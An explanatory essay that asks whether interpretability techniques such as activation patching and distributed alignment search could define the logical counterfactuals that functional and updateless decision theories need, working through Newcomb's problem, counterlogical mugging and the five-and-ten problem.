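# Can causal interventions on neural networks define logical counterfactuals for decision theory?

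## Decision problems that turn on the output of a computation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most versions tell the agent to work out what would follow from each available action and take the one whose consequences look best. Some recent versions instead have the agent ask what would follow if a fixed computation, such as its own decision procedure or a digit of pi, had a different output. A claim about what would be true if a mathematical or computational fact were different is a *logical counterfactual*, or *counterlogical*, and no definition of logical counterfactuals is generally accepted. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, do something that looks similar when they overwrite a value inside a network and observe what changes. Whether that operation could supply the missing definition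 is an open question, and no published work appears to have developed the proposal fully. The requirements for such a definition depend on the decision problems that call for it.

### Newcomb's problem and the identical twin

The oldest of these problems is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who was right 99% of the time in similar cases has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

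Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. If the agent learns that it takes only box B, it can be 99% sure that the box is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. If it learns that it takes both, it has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Let p be the probability that box B is already full. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, which the predictor usually predicts, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

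A prisoner's dilemma between identical programs has the same structure without any predictor. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two deterministic agents, each aware that the other is its exact copy, who must cooperate or defect without communicating. Mutual cooperation gives each a utility of 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats its copy's move as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation, and calculates an expected utility of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. It therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. The calculation relies on the outcomes worth 3 and 0, which cannot occur between identical programs.

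EDT does well in both cases but fails in others. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, so standard EDT recommends giving up a harmless pleasure, whereas CDT recommends smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Their functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. They say the two problems differ because the predictor, unlike the lesion, has a working model of how the agent decides. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum,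 although neither affects the other. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. What it takes for two systems to compute the same function is disputed. An FDT agent facing its twin imagines both of them defecting or both cooperating, and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, it imagines the prediction changing along with its choice, and takes one box.

Many philosophers reject the result, usually replying that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational people. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critic's essay, maintains that even in a variant where both boxes are transparent, those who leave the $1,000 behind are irrational, though most of them end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of deciding by how well agents who use it fare. We can leave that disagreement open here, because even a well-motivated theory can rest on an operation nobody has defined, and what follows concerns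 that operation.

### The do-operator, applied to an action and to a function

FDT borrows this operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated function. An *intervention*, which Pearl writes with the operator *do*, replaces the function that normally computes some variable with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Variables not downstream keep the values or probabilities they had.

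In a simple causal model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes both its act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the box's contents together determine the payoff. An observer who learns that the agent takes one box gains evidence that it was predisposed to do so, and therefore that the predictor expected this and filled the box. The intervention do(act = one box) cuts the link from predisposition to act, so it changes the payoff but not the probability that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT as the rule that picks the action a with the highest expected value under do(act = a).

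FDT uses the same operator on a different node. Its model replaces the predisposition with a variable for the output of the agent's decision function on its present inputs, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting that variable to "one box" makes the agent one-box and box B full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" gives an expected $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories differ in the lesion problem. No arrow runs from the function's output to the lesion, so intervening on the output does not change the risk of cancer.

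All of this assumes that FDT has a graph of how changing each logical variable would affect everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a more ambitious operator that would take any mathematical sentence and return the situation in which it is true, so that one could ask how likely one conjecture would be if another were false. They concede that nobody knows how to define it, so they have FDT take the graph as an input instead. Pearl has explained how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for logical graphs, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this gap as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Neural networks are appealing here because all of a trained network's functions are written down, and researchers can intervene on it directly.

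### From a coin to a digit

Wei Dai introduced the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is a program S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. To choose, it considers what would happen if S returned Y on that input. Every program that calls S would receive Y, and so, in effect, would any program that calls a different subroutine which always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical world as another program that contains S. The agent judges the consequences with a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings Dai left as an open problem.

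The theory is called "updateless" because the agent keeps the weights it initially gave to all the programs it cares about, instead of using X to rule some out. Later formulations express this by having the agent choose a *policy*, a rule that fixes its action for every observation it might receive, and follow the policy that looks best from its prior. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) briefly argue for this approach on the grounds that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on what it has seen, while the reverse is not always possible.

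*Counterfactual mugging* illustrates what this commits the agent to. The *Timeline of decision theory* credits it to Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. A reliable predictor, called Omega in this literature, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has come up heads, and Omega asks for the money. CDT and EDT agents refuse, although the reference entry *updateless decision theory* notes that before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing. UDT pays because, under the prior probabilities, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

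*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, describes a less contrived game with the same logic. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that any card she hides is high, and she loses a dollar each time she draws one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25. To get the better average, she has to hide her card even when it is low and showing it would cost her nothing.

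*Counterlogical mugging* replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact, such as a distant binary digit of pi that the agent cannot yet compute. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks the agent for 1 dollar. If the digit is 1, the predictor pays the agent 2 dollars, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. An agent with no information about the digit gives each value a probability of one half. The policy of paying then has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 dollars, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.

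Now suppose the agent gains enough computing power to check the digit, and it turns out to be 0. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason to pay even so. Imagine an AI that cannot compute the digit and has to write a successor program that can. The successor will face the bet, and its winnings go to the AI. The only choice that matters for the bet is whether the successor will pay or refuse, and the AI does better in expectation by writing one that pays. An agent that always acts as it would have programmed a successor to act must then pay its dollar even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The essay calls this startling, with some reason, since the agent still gives weight to a world that it has proved to be impossible.

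UDT therefore needs logical counterfactuals for two purposes. To compare paying with refusing, the agent has to suppose that *its own function* had a different output while the digit stayed the same. But when the digit is in fact 1, the predictor has to decide whether to pay by supposing that *the digit* were 0 and asking what the agent's unaltered program would then do. FDT, as applied to Newcomb's problem, needs only the supposition about the agent's output. With a coin, the predictor can make its question precise by running the program with the observation "heads". With a digit, the program can do the calculation itself. A commenter on the same essay objected that the bet is not well defined for this reason. An agent that verifies the digit would find that it is 1, so there is no fact about what it would do after verifying that it is 0, unless one imagines a fault in its reasoning. This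 difficulty disappears if the predictor merely *tells* the agent that the digit is 0 and the agent never checks, but the case then loses most of its interest.

One could try to cause the fault deliberately. If a single subroutine in the agent's program computed the digit, the predictor could overwrite its return value and run the rest of the program unchanged. This would be an intervention in Pearl's sense and would give a definite answer, but it is harder to say whether that answer would be right. A program also might not have such a subroutine.

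### Why possible worlds do not help

According to the standard theory of counterfactuals, due mainly to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds in which A holds. But a mathematical falsehood holds in no possible world. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* explains that when A is such a falsehood, there are no A-worlds in which B could fail, so the conditional is true whatever B is. The standard theory therefore makes all *counterpossibles*, conditionals with impossible antecedents, trivially true.

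Redefining "closest" will not help as long as the truth of a conditional depends only on the set of worlds where the antecedent holds and the subset where the consequent also holds. Both sets are empty when the antecedent is impossible, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. "If A were so, A would be so" is surely true even when A is impossible, so all counterpossibles are true.

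This result is useless to a decision-maker. If the agent's function in fact outputs "one box", then "had it output 'two boxes', the agent would have left with $1,000" and "had it output 'two boxes', the agent would have left with a billion dollars" are both true. Some philosophers, the vacuists, accept the general result and explain away the impression that counterpossibles differ in truth value. Others think the impression is correct. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* gives two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle. It seems true that if he had, the mathematicians of his day would have been surprised, but false that sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled. Many philosophers who accept this distinction propose adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. That makes room for the distinction, but someone still has to say which impossible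 world is the closest one in which a given function returns a different value, which is more or less the original question.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* uses a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to explain how an agent goes wrong if it proves things about its own source code instead of using a theory of counterfactuals.

The agent is a program A and its surroundings are a program U, and A has the source code of both. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

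Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the search. Then A finds it, or first finds some other proof with x greater than y. Either way A returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. "A returns 10" is false. In ordinary logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part may be, so the second half of P is true too.
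4. It follows that if P is provable, P is true. A's proof system can go through these same steps, and so it proves that conditional.
5. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P is provable, the search turns up a proof, and A takes the $5.

The agent has a sound proof that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. Because of this proof, the agent does not take the $10, which makes the proved statement true. *Embedded Agency* calls such a result a *spurious counterfactual*, and more thinking does not correct it.

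Assigning probabilities to the agent's own actions only partly solves the problem. An agent certain of its action cannot condition on any other, because the conditional probability would be 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined but can still be misleading. Suppose that an agent nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, it expects to be malfunctioning, with bad results, so it keeps turning left for no good reason. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results often works, but not always. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that comes from a rare random experiment, but would reject an applicant with a settled readiness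 to steal. Experience with random thefts would therefore teach the applicant the wrong lesson about deliberate ones.

### Two attempts at a formal account

Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper examines two ways to make counterlogicals precise enough for UDT. The first is a Pearl-style graph with a node for each algorithm as well as for each physical event. The graph is easy to draw for the twin prisoner's dilemma, where arrows run from a single node for the shared algorithm to both players' moves. Drawing a graph from a description of the world is harder, because the modeller would have to recognise the same algorithm in two physical systems, even when one of them runs it in another programming language or in deliberately obscured form. Partial resemblance adds to the difficulty. For example, an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise should depend on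 both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, but no known procedure produces that graph. There is also no rule for how a change at one algorithm's node should spread to algorithms that merely correlate with it.

The other attempt drops the graph and searches for proofs. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn to see whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the agent's taking that action implies that outcome. It returns the first action with such a proof. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either move yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. Nobody has to locate the agent's copies, because the proof search does so.

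Soares and Fallenstein list several defects in the procedure. No computer could run it, because it needs an oracle to determine whether a proof exists, though they can excuse this in a definition. It also cannot handle chance. The more serious fault appears when the procedure evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. It is provable in arithmetic that this program never outputs "Med". Since anything follows from a contradiction, it is also provable that if the program output "Med", it would get 3. If the search considers Med before High, the procedure reports Med as the best choice.

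The error cancels out when the procedure assesses its own choice. Suppose there were a proof that the procedure never takes some action. It would then be vacuously provable that taking this action leads to the best outcome. The search would return the action, contradicting the proof that it is never taken, unless the search found another action that implies the best outcome earlier. This protects only an agent reasoning about its own choice. A predictor in counterlogical mugging lacks the protection because it has to work out what someone else's program would do if a mathematical fact were different.

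These problems partly require sensible probabilities for mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved, and there has been progress on this since Soares and Fallenstein wrote. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market in which simple trading programs buy and sell shares in those sentences. The market price of a sentence is its probability, and as proofs are found, traders that have bet well gain influence over later prices. Such an algorithm can justify the starting probability of one half for a digit that is still too hard to compute, but it does not by itself determine what the agent would have done if the digit had been different.

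## How researchers intervene on a neural network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its *activations*. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write a network as a chain of functions, h₁ = f₀(x), h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on up to output = f_L(h_L), where x is the input and h₁, h₂ and the rest are vectors of activations. In a language model, the output is a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next.

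A chain like this is a structural causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that such models can represent both symbolic programs and neural networks. In a network, each neuron's activation is a variable, and the neuron's weights and non-linear function compute it from the activations that feed into the neuron. FDT has to take its graph as given, but a network's graph is its own computation, so anyone who has the weights can derive it.

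Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks in this respect with the weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or set exactly. They note that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network. But these facts concern a huge number of unlabelled quantities. No neuron is labelled "the agent's decision" or "the digit of pi", so researchers have to find such a quantity before they can intervene on it.

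### Activation patching

A researcher could set a neuron to any number, but an arbitrary number rarely means anything. *Activation patching* usually takes the new value from another run of the same network. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts:

1. *Base run.* The network processes "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome".
2. *Source run.* The network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". The researcher records its activations.
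3. *Overwrite.* The network starts on the Colosseum prompt again. At one layer and one position in the text, the researcher replaces its activations with those from the source run.
4. *Recomputation.* The later layers run as usual on the altered numbers, with the same weights. Everything upstream keeps its old value.
5. *Measurement.* The researcher compares the new output with the old one, for example by checking how much probability has moved from "Rome" to "Paris".

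The prompts should be as alike as possible. Both of these are English phrases that call for the name of a city, so the parts of the network that handle grammar have similar activations in each run, and swapping those activations has little effect.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", the patched activations were enough to produce that answer in this context. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but this inference is weaker because a network may hold the same information in two places, and its output may change only if both are patched. Researchers therefore seldom stop at one patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory work, which usually patches components one at a time to find those that matter, from confirmatory work, which patches many at once to check that a proposed set includes everything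 the task needs.

Some researchers also use "activation patching" for replacing activations with zeros, averages or noise, which others call ablation. Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's internal vectors, and *interchange intervention* for one that takes the new value from a run on another input. Researchers can perform the same interchange intervention on an ordinary program and on a network, then compare the results.

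### An adder whose 1 + 3 comes to 9

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a hypothetical network that adds three numbers perfectly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S, holds the third number separately, and then adds it to S. A short program can do the same. On the input [1, 3, 5], the program's partial sum is 4 and its output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If the program runs on [1, 3, 5] again, but with the 4 in S replaced by the 9 from the other run, the output changes to 14 because the third number is still 5.

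The adder now computes as though 1 + 3 were 9. Its inputs are still 1 and 3, and its last step still adds correctly. Only the result of one addition has changed, and that change carries through to the output. The intervention therefore gives a definite answer, 14, to a question with an impossible antecedent, whereas the standard possible-worlds account would make every answer trivially true.

The Stanford researchers use the example only to explain how to test a hypothesis about a network, and its connection with logical counterfactuals is an inference from their work. The connection is also limited, because the intervention changes only one computation of the sum. If another part of the program added 1 and 3 independently, it would still get 4.

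To test the hypothesis, a researcher picks a place in the network that might hold S and performs the same swap there. If the network then outputs 14, that is some evidence that this place plays the role of S. The researcher would establish this by showing that the network and the program agree on every pair of inputs.

The swap is necessary because a network can contain information that it never uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a tiny adder with three hidden neurons. For inputs i, j and k, the neurons hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the middle neuron. On [1, 3, 5] they hold 4, 9 and 5. Anyone looking for the partial sum i + j would find it in the first neuron, but replacing that 4 with a 9 leaves the output at 9, because the output doesn't depend on the first neuron.

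### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* makes this kind of test general. Let N be a network and A a simpler algorithm. An *abstraction map*, τ, translates a state of N into a state of A, that is, into a value for each of A's variables. Another map, ω, pairs each permitted intervention i on N with a matching intervention ω(i) on A. The algorithm A is an abstraction of N under these maps if, for every permitted i,

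τ(N run under i) = A run under ω(i).

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains that intervening on the network and then translating to the algorithm must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

A *constructive* abstraction restricts which maps are allowed. Each variable of A has its own group of neurons, the groups do not overlap, and τ computes each variable's value from its group alone. Neurons outside these groups are not part of the abstraction.

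Insisting on separate groups of neurons can hide structure that is really there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold (with the weights rounded)

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

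and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four possible inputs. The obvious algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into a variable V₂, and returns "true" if both are true. Take (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source. Replacing V₁ with its source value makes the algorithm return "true". In the network, replacing h₁ with its source value moves it from −0.34 to 0.60, while h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". V₁ therefore does not correspond to h₁.

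The network's weights apply a 20-degree rotation, which spreads both p and q over both neurons. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees separates p and q again, giving (0, 1) for the base state and (1, 1) for the source state. Replacing the base state's first coordinate with the source state's turns the base state into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88. The network now outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

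A *distributed* abstraction allows for this. An invertible function φ re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates, and each variable of A then gets its own group of coordinates instead of its own group of neurons. In the example φ is a rotation, but the definition does not require one. Sutter and colleagues, who call φ the *alignment map*, prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial without some limit on φ.

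Researchers mostly test interchange interventions, which replace values inside a network with values it computes on another input. This limit to values the network can compute would matter for counterlogical mugging, though the interpretability papers do not discuss that case. Suppose the bet is on a binary digit of pi that is 1, and part of an agent's network can compute the nth digit for any n. A predictor could record that part's state for an n whose digit is 0 and patch it into the run that computes the digit in the bet. If the network could compute only the digit in the bet, it would have no such state to copy.

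### Scoring the match

Perfect matches are rare in networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers report *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of patching tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

IIA = matching outputs ÷ interventions tested.

If the base and source inputs are always the same, patching changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. Otherwise the two can differ. In their 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe another network for "p and q" that is right on all four inputs. There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network fails six of them by outputting "false" where the algorithm returns "true", so its IIA is 81.25%. A single training step on an intervention raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs. Networks with the same input-output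 behaviour can therefore behave differently under intervention.

IIA compares only final outputs and, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out, doesn't account for the algorithm's other variables or its causal graph. There are also usually too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so the score depends on which pairs the researcher samples.

### Distributed alignment search

In the "p and q" network, the right rotation was plain from the weights. In a larger network it has to be found, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper, learns it from examples. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions to allot to each variable. Let h_base and h_source be the layer's activations in the two runs. In notation close to that of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations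 from causal interventions on neural networks*, the patched state is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source].

R rotates both vectors into the new coordinates. The matrix D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets all others to zero. I is the identity matrix, so I − D keeps only the coordinates that D sets to zero. The sum therefore takes the variable's coordinates from the source run and all others from the base run. R⁻¹ rotates the result back, and the network continues from h′.

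To learn R, the researcher prepares K examples. Each has a base input x, a source input, and a label c, which is the algorithm's output under the matching intervention. DAS then adjusts R by gradient descent to minimise

Loss(R) = −(1/K) × the sum over all examples of log p(c | x, h′),

where p(c | x, h′) is the probability that the patched network gives to c. The loss is low when the patched network reliably produces the algorithm's counterfactual output. Only R changes during this training. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

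Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In their best run, DAS aligned this algorithm with the network's first layer with an IIA of 100%. The best alignment they found with whole neurons reached 73%. At the third layer, DAS did little better than the 50% expected by chance.

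Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, and they take this as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. It could raise the IIA when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, so a high IIA in a very large network is weaker evidence, because the search can more easily find a match that training did not create.

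Later work extended the method to language models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns how many dimensions a variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS in studying how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, and attributes this reasoning to ordinary base-10 addition.

### How much the framework covers

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues claim that causal abstraction provides a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside networks. They describe a long list of methods in its terms:

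- activation patching, path patching (which patches a connection between components), causal mediation analysis and causal tracing
- circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and concept erasure, which all rely on disabling or replacing parts of a network
- sparse autoencoders, differential binary masking and DAS, which look for meaningful features in the activations
- activation steering, which pushes a network's behaviour in a chosen direction, often by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

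In this framework, each method is described as a choice of a simple algorithm, a translation and a set of interventions. For ablation, the algorithm has only an input, an output and a switch that records whether the component is disabled. Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how. Sparse autoencoders fit the framework only approximately, because in practice they never reconstruct the activations exactly. The framework describes these methods in the same terms, but they do not all support equally strong conclusions. Geiger and colleagues argue that if interchange interventions reveal a network's algorithm, they also provide a way to control the network, but successful control does not reveal the algorithm. Steering can work by pushing the network into an off-distribution state, one that it does not reach on any ordinary input.

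### Claims about outputs and claims about algorithms

Anyone with the weights can run the network to check the claim "With these activations overwritten, the network outputs 14", because it is only about the network's output. The claim "If its sum of 1 and 3 were 9, the network would output 14" is about the algorithm that the network runs, and it assumes that the overwritten activations hold a sum. Showing that the network adds correctly on ordinary inputs cannot establish that assumption, however many inputs are tested.

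Interventions can provide evidence about a network that its ordinary behaviour cannot. For the task with two pairs of objects, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the first object and does all the computation in the final step. Like the algorithm that checks each pair, it solves the task, so the two agree on every ordinary input. Under intervention, however, it matched the network only about half the time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on this kind of evidence and uses causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a system to implement a computation.

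But even a perfect IIA can leave it unclear what a variable contains. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace of the activations that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100%. A further rotation then split this subspace into parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the subspace that seemed to store whether one word entails the other actually stored which words they were. Splitting the subspace the same way in the network that compared pairs of objects gave an IIA of only about 51%, which suggests that this network did store whether the objects in a pair were equal.

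The difference matters for counterlogicals. Overwriting the subspace in BERT gives the later layers a different pair of words, though it might look like supposing that a taxi is not a car. The Stanford adder raises the same problem. Suppose that the place thought to hold the partial sum actually holds the first two numbers separately. The swap then copies in 4 and 5, and the output is still 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. The experiment has then shown what the network would do if its first two inputs were 4 and 5, which is an ordinary counterfactual because nothing in it is impossible. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could look for a part of the activations that carries only the first number. If swapping that part alone changed the output to 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, the network would be storing the numbers and not their sum.

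## The view that learned models can supply the counterfactuals

On the most hopeful view, a capable agent already works out what would follow if its own computations came out differently, and researchers could find this ability in a trained network and use it. The arguments for this view come from discussions of planning and from the philosophy of mathematics. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a value inside a network and check whether later layers use the new value.

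### Planning with a simplified model

The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong while proving things about its own source code. An agent that plans with a rough model of the world might avoid this problem. Suppose its model has a single node for "what I do", which stands for the act, the output of the agent's program, and whatever else would have to be different for the program to produce that output. The agent sets the node to "take the $10", and the model predicts that the agent will end up with $10. The agent can't derive a contradiction because the model leaves out the details needed to do so.

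People seem to do something similar. Someone who was never going to accept a job can still give a sensible account of what would have happened if they had, without explaining how their brain could have reached that decision. If this is right, logical counterfactuals may not need a separate solution. An agent that learns to build good approximate models would also learn to handle logical counterfactuals, and a theory of them would be part of a theory of how agents build such models.

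Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives a reason to expect this ability in any good decision-maker. Let f be the agent's decision function and x its situation, and suppose that f(x) is in fact b. To establish that b is best, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) were some other action c. It is impossible for f(x) to be c, but Topper infers that an optimal decision function must be dealing with such questions somehow. If so, a network that chooses well contains answers to them, and interpretability researchers might be able to extract them. The inference is not secure, however, because a network could choose well as a result of training that rewarded good choices, without representing the alternatives at all.

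Appealing to simplified models also leaves open which details belong in the node. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent will cooperate if its model has one node covering both its own move and its twin's, but defect if the model has a separate node for each move. Both models are simple, and both can correctly predict that the two moves will match, so predictive accuracy does not determine which one the agent should plan with.

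### Supposing only what the agent does not know to be false

One proposal for constraining this kind of reasoning is that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent only if the agent does not already know that the antecedent is false.

An agent that has never factorised 8,051 can suppose that the number is prime and infer that 16,102, which is twice as large, has exactly four divisors. It cannot infer that 2 + 2 = 5, because it has not found the contradiction that would let it infer anything. The supposition changes a few connected beliefs and leaves the rest unchanged. If the agent later finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, it has to give up the supposition and any conclusions that depend on it.

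This suits an agent that is still deliberating. Until it decides, it does not know what its decision function will return, so it may suppose each possible output. Counterlogical mugging is harder to handle this way, because once the agent has verified that the digit is 0, UDT's reason for paying still involves a case in which the digit is 1, which the agent now knows to be false. The predictor has the same problem when the digit is 1. The agent could go back to the beliefs it held before it checked, but then it needs a way to reason as if it had not done the calculation, and overwriting the stored result is an obvious candidate.

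### Treating a mathematical fact as a variable

*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) uses interventions to evaluate ordinary counterfactuals in a structural causal model. Formally, an intervention can set a variable to a value that its original equation could not have produced. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, by the philosophers Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, proposes intervening on mathematical facts within structural equations too.

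Counterlogical mugging is easy to write in this form:

- D = the chosen binary digit of pi
- A = what the agent does if the predictor asks it for a dollar
- Payoff = −1 if D = 0 and A = pay; 2 if D = 1 and A = pay; otherwise 0.

Even if D is really 1, one can replace the first equation with D = 0 and solve the other two. Someone might object that no possible world has this digit of pi equal to 0. A defender can reply that ordinary interventions also override the rule that fixes a variable. For example, CDT sets an agent's act even if the agent's predisposition made any other act impossible. The cases still differ, because other mathematical facts entail the digit's value. Hence the main objection to the whole approach is that one cannot change a single mathematical fact and leave the others as they were.

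In this example, a person wrote the structural equations after deciding that the digit affects only the payoff. A trained network would supply equations that nobody had to choose specifically to define the counterfactual.

### The proposal as a procedure

Combining these ideas with activation patching gives a procedure for comparing policies:

1. *Find the variable.* Locate the part of the network's activations that carries the output of the computation in question, for example with DAS.
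2. *Set it.* Patch in the state that stands for the supposed output.
3. *Run forward.* Let the later layers recompute everything downstream.
4. *Read off the result.* This may be a predicted utility or an action.
5. *Compare.* Repeat the run for each policy and each supposed value, weight the results by their prior probabilities, and pick the policy with the highest total.

There are two quite different ways to use it. In one, the agent edits its own *world model*, the part of it that predicts what will happen. Let W be the world model, D its variable for the digit, and F its variable for the policy that the agent's decision function returns. The expected utility of a policy π is then

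EU(π) = the sum over d of P(d) × U(W run with D set to d and F set to π),

where P(d) is the prior probability that the digit is d, and U is the utility that the model predicts. In counterlogical mugging the agent needs four runs, one for each combination of digit and policy. If the model predicts the payoffs correctly, weights of one half favour paying, as in the earlier calculation. The agent gets the same answer after it has verified the digit, because the edit overwrites what it found.

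The editing does not provide the formula's weights of one half, which have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a logical inductor. The world model must also have learned that the predictor's forecast depends on F. If it stores the forecast as a separate fact, setting F does not change the forecast, and the agent refuses to pay, as a CDT agent would.

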